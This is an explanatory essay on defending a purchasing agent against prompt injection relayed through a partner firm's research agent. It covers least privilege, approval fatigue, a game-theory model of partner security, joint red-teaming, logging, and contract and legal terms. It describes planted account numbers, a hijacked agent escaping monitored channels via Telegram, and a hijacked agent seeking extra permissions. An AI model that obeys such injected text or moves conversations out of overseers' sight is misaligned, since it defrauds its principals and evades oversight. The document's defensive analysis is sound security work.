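Least privilege is more useful when it applies to a task rather than to an agent. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that tries to renew an expiring document-signing subscription so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount are within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract. OpenAI recommends giving each task its own token, which the software exchanges for short-lived credentials that cover one resource and one kind of action.

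The manufacturer could split the purchasing agent's work in two. Filing a market report requires only write access to a market database. Paying an invoice requires the contract archive and the payment tool, but no market reports. An instruction in the report would then reach an agent that has no payment tool at that moment, and questions from the research firm's agent would reach one that can't look up invoices.

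An agent can still misuse permissions that its task needs. A Sophos author points out in SC Media that a sandbox doesn't stop an agent with internet access from leaking secrets it legitimately holds. He recommends tools with a fixed function, where the agent chooses only the tool and its inputs, and a separate program holds the credentials and makes the call.

Even then, the payee is an input that an attacker can falsify. The manufacturer can avoid this by building a payment tool that accepts only a supplier number and an invoice number and looks up the account itself. The agent then never handles an account number, so an attacker would have to change the supplier's record to redirect the payment.

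Splitting tasks makes the agent less useful. It can no longer read about a supplier's difficulties and hold back a payment in the same run, which may be what the manufacturer wanted it to do. OpenAI warns that staff may turn to less governed tools when controls obstruct legitimate work.

### Checking facts against an independent source

Suppliers sometimes change banks, so the manufacturer needs a way to update their account details. A format check, a filter and a restricted reader would all accept the attacker's account number just as they would a genuine new one, and a policy check would refuse both. To tell the two numbers apart, the manufacturer needs a source that the attacker can't also control.

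A phone call to the supplier meets this condition if the number comes from the signed contract. Checking the supplier's website does not, because the attacker has already altered a page there. Asking a second research firm may not either, because that firm may have read the same page. The manufacturer's own archive is independent only if no agent can copy partners' data into it.

*Firewalls* suggests comparing numerical values with trusted reference services and flagging implausible ones, such as a price of €30 a night for a five-star hotel in central Paris. This can catch a manipulated price if it is far enough from the normal range, but it doesn't work for account numbers, since one valid number is as plausible as another.

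Calling suppliers is practical for checking facts that rarely change. If, for illustration, the manufacturer has 200 suppliers and each changes banks once every five years, it needs about 40 calls a year. Calls are less practical for prices and delivery times, which change constantly and which the manufacturer pays the research firm to collect. It could still ask a supplier for a binding quote before placing a large order, but for smaller decisions it would have to accept some risk of acting on a false figure.

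### Human confirmation and approval fatigue

Unit 42 considers human approval the most effective defence against a malicious partner agent, provided the request goes through a channel the model can't influence. The software pauses the agent and shows the request in a fixed part of the application or as a notification on another device. OpenAI adds that the reviewer should see the proposed effect and its destination. For a change of bank account, that means the old number, the new number and where the new one came from, all taken directly from the databases. If the agent wrote the explanation, it could repeat the attacker's story without detecting that it was false, as the coding tools did in the tests with forged data.

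Approval stops any attack that ends in an action on the approval list, but it doesn't undo a disclosure already made in conversation. Unit 42 therefore also recommends showing users what the agent is doing while it works, though an employee would have to be watching at the right moment.

The main objection is approval fatigue. People who have to confirm many harmless requests stop reading them. Costa and colleagues mention this risk, and Meta lists blind confirmation among the ways in which a design that follows the Rule of Two can still fail. Neither says how often it happens, but simple arithmetic shows why volume matters. Suppose an employee receives *N* requests a day and can examine *m* of them properly, chosen at random. If *N* is larger than *m*, a fraudulent request escapes proper examination with probability

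1 − *m*/*N*

With 100 requests and time for 20, that is 80%.

The objection is strong if the manufacturer has to confirm every payment. With 200 suppliers that each send one invoice a month, that would mean 2,400 confirmations a year, almost all for accounts it has used before. The objection is much weaker if the manufacturer has to confirm only account changes, of which there would be about 40 a year. Ordinary software has to select the requests that need approval, because a hijacked model could classify the fraudulent one as routine.

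Sending employees fewer requests doesn't help if they have nothing to check them against. An employee who sees a new account number and a note that it came from the market report can only guess whether the number is right, so the request has to lead them to make the phone call.

### The attack on the manufacturer with the controls in place

Suppose the manufacturer has adopted all these controls, and the attacker again hides a passage on the supplier's page. The passage hijacks the research firm's agent, and the firm sends a correctly signed report containing the false account number.

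1. The manufacturer's software converts the report into fields. If the format has no field for bank accounts, the number disappears and the attack is over.
2. If there is such a field, the number passes the format check. The conversion has removed any instructions around it, and the filter finds nothing suspicious.
3. The task that files the report has no access to payments or supplier records. It stores the number as a proposed change with the label "untrusted".
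4. An invoice falls due. The purchasing agent passes the supplier number and the invoice number to the payment tool, which uses the old account because the record hasn't changed. The supplier gets its money.
5. The proposed change goes to an employee, who calls the supplier on the number in the contract. The supplier says that it hasn't changed banks, and the employee rejects the change.

The earlier steps protect the current payment, but only the phone call reveals that the number is false. If the employee approves the change without calling, the next invoice goes to the attacker, even though all the software worked as designed.

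Multiplying the controls' failure rates would be a mistake, because the same attack can get past all of them. A false account number, for example, passes the format, the filter and the reader because it looks exactly like a real one. The fixed format and data reduction together let through 3.4% of attacks in one study, and Agent-Sentry let through 6.8% in another. The combined rate would be about 0.2% only if these failures were independent.

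The attacker could also plant a false price or delivery time instead of trying to divert the payment. It would pass the first two steps as well, and nobody would call the supplier to check it, because the manufacturer uses such figures every day. The manufacturer might then order from the wrong supplier. This would benefit a dishonest competitor more than a thief, and the loss would usually be smaller than that from a diverted invoice.

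## What must be agreed with the partner?

The manufacturer's own controls can't prevent a hijacked agent from writing the report. Only the research firm can screen the pages its agent reads, pay for a model that resists injection well, or keep a copy of each page. The firm may have little reason to do these things unless a contract obliges it to.

### Why a partner may protect itself too little

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) models decisions of this kind, with airline baggage as its main example. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it usually has no time to screen bags that arrive from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 began its journey in Malta, and nobody inspected the bag when it changed planes in Frankfurt and London. The comparison suits agents well because an injection can also pass through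 the research firm without harming it and then harm the client.

In the model, two parties each decide whether to pay *c* for protection. An unprotected party suffers a direct breach with probability *p* and passes a breach on to the other party with probability *q*. A breach causes a loss *L*, and a second breach adds nothing to it. Protection prevents direct breaches and keeps the party from passing any on, but it doesn't stop breaches passed on by the other party. The table shows one party's expected cost, with illustrative values of *L* = 1,000,000, *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.4 and *c* = 80,000.

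| Choice | The other party invests | The other party does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | *c* = 80,000 | *c* + *qL* = 480,000 |
| Do not invest | *pL* = 100,000 | *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* = 460,000 |

If the other party invests, investing pays when *c* < *pL*, which is 100,000 here. If the other party doesn't, investing pays only when *c* + *qL* < *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL*. This simplifies to *c* < *pL*(1 − *q*), which lowers the threshold to 60,000. Protection is worth less in the second case because the loss may come through the other party anyway.

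A cost of 80,000 lies between the two thresholds, so the situation is stable if both parties invest and also if neither does. If both invest, each pays 80,000 and would lose 20,000 by stopping. If neither invests, each faces an expected cost of 460,000, and investing alone would add 20,000 to that. An agreement can move the parties from neither investing to both investing, and it needs little enforcement once each believes the other will comply. A subsidy of slightly more than 20,000 to one party would also work, because that party would then invest regardless and the other would follow.

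If protection cost 150,000, a promise would not be enough. Each party would save money by breaking it, although both would be far better off if both kept it. Kunreuther and Heal point out that this is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, which takes a penalty or a payment to solve.

Two of the model's assumptions need care. The first is the high value of *q*, 0.4, which fits a research firm that attackers use mainly as a route to its clients. For computer networks, Kunreuther and Heal take *q* to be no larger than *p*. If *q* were 0.1, the lower threshold would be 90,000, and both parties would invest without any agreement.

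The other assumption is that a second breach adds no further loss. This is realistic for a plane crash but not for diverted invoices, where two thefts cost more than one. If losses add up, investing is worthwhile whenever *c* < *pL*, whatever the other party does. Even then, neither party counts the loss it passes on to the other when deciding whether to invest.

### When most of the loss falls on the client

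That remaining problem is severe if one party has much more at stake than the other. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extended the model to parties with unequal stakes. Suppose a hijacked agent costs the research firm 50,000 in repairs and lost business, but costs the manufacturer 1,000,000. The firm's expected direct loss is only 5,000, so it will not spend 80,000 on protection, whatever the manufacturer does. But its unprotected agent exposes the manufacturer to an expected loss of 400,000.

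The manufacturer would gain even if it paid the full cost of the firm's protection, for example through a higher fee. Alternatively, the agreement could make the firm liable for losses it passes on. In the symmetrical model, a liable party invests whenever *c* < (*p* + *q*)*L*. For the research firm, the equivalent limit is 5,000 plus 400,000, well above the cost of protection.

Liability has two weaknesses. Someone has to prove where the loss came from, and Kunreuther and Heal note that investigators of the Lockerbie bombing needed months of forensic work to identify the bag that held the bomb. The firm must also be able to pay. If it could pay the manufacturer no more than 150,000, its expected liability would be 60,000. Adding its own expected loss brings the total to 65,000, so it would still not spend 80,000.

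The manufacturer could require the firm to carry insurance. This secures compensation, but an insured firm has less reason to be careful unless the insurer inspects its precautions. Brookings' *Interdependent security implications for homeland security policy and other areas* recommends combining insurance with regulation and third-party inspections. Whichever method the manufacturer chooses, it can't see the protection it gets, so the contract must also provide a way to check it.

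### The Gradient Institute's three tiers

Reid and colleagues give the most detailed public list of what such an agreement could contain. Their framework, published in August 2026 under the name of Australia's AI Safety Institute, sorts systems of agents by how much governance the agents share.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Basis of trust | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | It knows where every agent comes from | That organisation |
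| Federated governance | Several organisations under agreed rules | The shared framework | Each organisation, and the framework |
| Open environment | No common authority | Verification, or no trust at all | Each organisation, and collective action |

An organisation can move to a riskier tier without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human suppliers or customers changes tier when one of them starts using an agent. The research firm, for example, might replace the analyst who has written its reports for years with an agent. The contract should therefore require the firm to say when an agent writes or sends its reports, and when the firm changes the agent's underlying model.

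An ordinary market research contract does not create federated governance, because it contains no rules for agents. Even a contract with such rules binds only the two companies. The supplier's page comes from the open environment, and its author has not agreed to any rules.

For injections that spread from agent to agent, which Reid and colleagues call cascading infection, they divide the controls as follows.

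| Who applies them | Controls |
|---|---|
| Each organisation | Filtering of input and output, paraphrasing, minimal permissions |
| The agreement between organisations | Joint red-teaming and evaluation |
| Shared infrastructure | Monitored channels, tracing of data across hand-offs |

The manufacturer can apply the first row on its own side, and a contract could require the firm to do the same. The other rows require the two companies to work together. Reid and colleagues give no success rates for these controls, so their list is better evidence of who can act than of how much each action would help.

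### Testing the two systems together

Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. In a joint exercise, the testers compromise one agent and see how far the compromise spreads. Reid and colleagues consider joint exercises essential because testing agents individually can't reliably reveal this spread.

The manufacturer and the research firm could run such a test on copies of their systems. They would set up 300 pages, each with a hidden passage that gives a harmless dummy account number, and have the research agent report on them. They would then count how often the number appears in a report, which measures the firm's exposure, and how often the purchasing agent proposes to use it, which measures how easily a compromise spreads between the companies. Published research does not include the second measurement.

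If none of the 300 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1%, since the upper 95% limit after *n* failures and no successes is roughly 3/*n*. This limit applies only to attacks like the ones tested, and an attacker who revises a text after each failure would probably succeed more often. The result also no longer applies once either company changes its model or standing instructions, so the contract should specify which changes require a new test and who pays for it.

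If the partner refuses, a company can build a stand-in for the partner's agent and test against that. Reid and colleagues consider this less valid because the result depends on guesses about how the real agent works. The test would still show how the purchasing agent reacts to a poisoned report.

### Sources and approved channels

The contract can require the research firm to attach a source to every value it reports. Reid and colleagues recommend taint tracing, which uses origin tags like those in multi-CaMeL. The tag on a reported price could contain the address of the page it came from and the time the agent read that page.

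Tags are useful even when they don't stop an attack. If the firm learns in June that a supplier's page contained an injection in May, the manufacturer can use the tags to find every value that came from that page. Without them, it would have to distrust all the reports from that period. Tags are less precise when an agent combines many pages. A one-paragraph summary of 40 pages has 40 origins, so its tags give little help in finding the bad page. The firm should tag individual facts wherever it can.

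The two companies can also agree that their agents will communicate only through approved, monitored channels. Otherwise, an agent may move a conversation elsewhere, which Reid and colleagues call substrate escape. In a demonstration they cite, the security company Zenity Labs used an injection to make an OpenClaw agent set up a new chat connection and accept messages through it from an attacker's bot on Telegram. A list of permitted connections would have blocked this. At the research firm, such a list would also make it harder for a hijacked agent to forward the manufacturer's answers to an attacker.

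A monitored channel doesn't protect against a false account number in the report, since the report is supposed to travel through it.

### Logs that both companies can use

To trace a false value back to the page it came from, investigators need both companies' logs and a way to match the entries. Reid and colleagues propose that each organisation sign the records of its own agents' actions, and that a shared identity system link these records in a log that no participant can secretly change. For two companies, recording the same report number in both logs would already help a lot.

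Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, sets out what such records can prove. The paper is a conceptual draft by an independent researcher and tests no system, but its distinctions are useful:

- A hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file, shows that the file has not changed since someone recorded the hash.
- A timestamp from an outside service shows that the record existed by a certain time.
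- A signature shows which key signed the record.
- A log entry shows that an event passed through the logging software.

None of these shows that the content is true or that the log is complete. A hash could still be useful to the research firm, which may not want to reveal the pages it relies on for commercial reasons. The firm could keep a copy of each page and send the manufacturer only the hash. In a dispute, the firm would produce the copy, and the manufacturer could check that it matched the hash. A match would not prove that the agent had read that version of the page.

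To detect missing entries, Brömme suggests a coverage rate

*C* = *M* / *N*

where *N* is the number of events that should have produced a record and *M* is the number of those for which a valid record exists. Suppose the firm's network equipment counts 400 page requests in a week and the agent's log contains 388 of them. Coverage is 97%, and the poisoned page could be among the missing 12. *N* has to come from an independent source. If the firm took it from the agent's own log, *N* would also be 388 and coverage would appear to be 100%.

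Full logs may contain personal data that the firm has to delete after some time. The manufacturer should still ask the firm to keep page copies for at least as long as a diverted invoice could go unnoticed, which could be several months.

### Incident notice and revocation

Reid and colleagues recommend that the agreement require participants to share incident reports. One poisoned page can affect the reports of all the research firm's clients, and each client might otherwise have to discover the problem alone.

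A duty to report a "security breach" might never apply to a hijacked agent, because nobody has broken into the firm's systems. It would be better to require notice whenever there is evidence that an agent followed an instruction from outside content, or that a report contained a value planted by an outsider, even if nobody lost money. The notice should name the affected reports so that clients can withdraw the values. The firm may lose customers by giving honest notice, so the contract could reduce its liability when it reports promptly and increase it when it reports late.

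A notice helps only if it arrives before the damage is final. Reid and colleagues suggest waiting periods before transactions take effect. If the manufacturer waited five working days before activating a new bank account, a notice on the third day would still prevent the payment.

The manufacturer must also be able to cut off the firm's agent at once. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer lowers its procurement agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a several-day negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Access tokens can also delay a change in permissions. If a token is valid for eight hours and the receiving software doesn't check for revocation, a hijacked partner agent could keep its access for up to eight hours after the manufacturer withdraws it. Checking permissions at every call avoids this.

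Revoking the agent's access doesn't remove what it has already delivered. The contract should also let the manufacturer suspend the connection on suspicion without breaching its duty to buy the reports, since it may otherwise wait for proof.

### What signed agent cards add

An agent card tells other software where to reach an agent and how to authenticate to it. *Card Signing*, from the documentation of the agent-building framework AG2, explains that anyone who can alter the card could redirect a company's messages to another server or remove the authentication requirement. A signature prevents this. The publisher puts the card into a standard form, with fixed rules for spacing and the order of entries, and signs the result. The recipient puts the card into the same form, obtains the publisher's public key and uses it to check the signature.

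According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, publishers may sign their cards under the A2A standard, and clients should verify any signature. In AG2, developers have to switch on signing and verification separately. A client that also accepts unsigned cards gains little from checking signatures, because an attacker could remove them. The two companies should therefore agree to require signed cards, and agree on which keys are valid and how each company will learn that a key has been withdrawn.

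Leaving such choices open can be dangerous. Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) tested another protocol, the Agent Communication Protocol, in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* and found that making message signatures optional led to serious weaknesses in message integrity. They assessed A2A only from published literature.

A card signature covers the card and nothing the agent later sends, and signing the reports too would not make them true.

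### Authority for one task

AGNTCY is a project that develops open infrastructure for agents and promotes its own identity service. Its *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* distinguishes two kinds of authority. An agent's standing authority stays the same from task to task, while task-bound authority covers certain actions for one task and ends with it, like the short-lived credentials that OpenAI recommends. A task-bound credential would also name the agent and the task.

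Such a credential might allow the research firm's agent to submit a report on one supplier's prices and delivery times this week. It would not allow the agent to ask about open invoices, or to change a bank account if the manufacturer's software treated that as a separate action. The hijacked agent could still submit a false price, because the credential allows it to submit prices.

A2A supports only part of this. Since version 1.0, an agent can pause mid-task and ask for authorisation, and the request can pass up a chain of agents until it reaches a person. But the standard doesn't define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. It warns developers not to assume that a permission covers later messages in the same task, unless the software, the issuer or an extension provides for this.

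A second gap is that A2A messages have no field for the requested action. The receiving agent has to infer the action from free text, which makes permissions hard to enforce. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the sender declares the action. The receiver would treat the declaration as untrusted and use it only to narrow what the sender may do. If the research agent declared "submit market report" and then asked about invoices, the manufacturer's software could refuse the request under a fixed rule.

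Neither this extension nor a standard format for task-bound credentials exists yet, and AGNTCY's service does not issue such credentials. In the meantime, two companies could define their own format, but they would have to maintain it themselves.

An attacker could also exploit the new authorisation request. A hijacked research agent might pause its task and say it needs access to the invoice list to complete a supplier's profile. The employee who approves or rejects the request would then read an explanation influenced by the attacker. The manufacturer should therefore limit in advance which permissions a partner's agent can request.

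### Which duties already apply

Few laws deal specifically with partner agents, but general rules on suppliers cover some of them. The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including several branches of manufacturing. Article 21 requires them to manage cybersecurity risks, including risks from their direct suppliers and service providers. Article 20 makes management responsible, and Article 23 governs incident reports. A manufacturer covered by the directive would have to consider the research firm's agent as a supplier risk. Market research is not a listed sector, so the firm would probably have such duties only through its contract.

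Brömme points out that NIS2 does not establish a general model of evidence for AI agents, so the manufacturer could not use it to determine which pages the firm must log or for how long. Brömme also lists the EU AI Act's requirements on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, but these apply to high-risk systems, and an agent that drafts payments to suppliers is probably not one.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, is more specific about contracts. Article 30 requires contracts for IT services to cover help during incidents and termination rights. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also include reporting duties and inspection and audit rights, and may require the supplier to take part in penetration tests. These terms resemble much of Reid and colleagues' list, although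 DORA doesn't mention AI agents.

DORA would not apply to the manufacturer. If a bank bought the same reports, it would have to decide whether a continuous feed from the research firm's agent counts as such a service. The definition includes data services provided through computer systems on an ongoing basis, so the feed plausibly counts, while a report that an analyst emails once a year probably doesn't.

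The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on guidance for agent identity and authorization. Its cybersecurity centre, which develops example designs with industry, released a draft concept paper in February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference session announcement, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST summarises the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invites further feedback there on a rolling basis. The work so far imposes no duties on suppliers, but a finished design could give small companies a standard to adopt instead of negotiating their own.

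### Can small partners meet such terms?

A market-research firm with ten employees may have no security staff. If it had to run joint tests, keep signed logs and manage credentials for every client, it might lose money on the contract or give up the client. The manufacturer could then end up with a few large suppliers that run the same models, which would make simultaneous failures more likely.

The objection is strong for joint red-teaming and independently checked logs, which are expensive because they need specialists and have to continue for as long as the agents change. It is much weaker for the other terms. Naming a source for each price, disclosing the use of an agent and phoning clients about a suspected injection require discipline more than money, and a fixed report format could save the firm work.

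Some of that cost comes from duplication. If 20 clients each demand their own test, the firm must take part in 20 tests of much the same agent. One independent inspection that all 20 accept would be far cheaper, though it would not show how each client's agent reacts to the firm's reports. Kunreuther and Heal similarly suggest that industry associations could set common security rules and let members refuse to deal with companies that don't follow them. For logging, Brömme suggests that small teams use outside audit services or observers with read-only access instead of a separate department.

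Connections between companies are also becoming easier to set up. Usually, each agent has to register with each partner's authorisation system and exchange a secret with it, so a firm with three agents and 20 clients would need 60 registrations. AGNTCY describes a draft internet standard that would make these registrations unnecessary by letting an agent identify itself with a web address where its public keys are published.

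A marketplace or other intermediary could provide the logs, channels and identity checks for many small firms at once. Reid and colleagues include such arrangements in federated governance. But the intermediary would then hold trusted connections to all its users, the kind of access that made Salesloft Drift so valuable to attackers. Experience with small participants is also limited. Reid and colleagues cite one real collaboration in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns rather than customer data, a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift. Banks can afford far more security work than a small research firm.

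If the potential loss is large, the client can pay for the partner's protection. In the earlier example, the manufacturer would be better off even after covering the firm's entire cost of 80,000. If the expected loss from the firm's agent were 20,000, the same protection would cost more than it saved, and the manufacturer would do better to limit what the connection can do.

If a partner can't meet the terms, the manufacturer could treat its agent like an unknown one in an open environment, accepting only prices in a fixed format and refusing bank details and questions. Or it could leave the agents unconnected and have an employee read the reports. Either choice is safer than a contract full of promises the partner can't keep, because the manufacturer might rely on those promises and relax its own controls.
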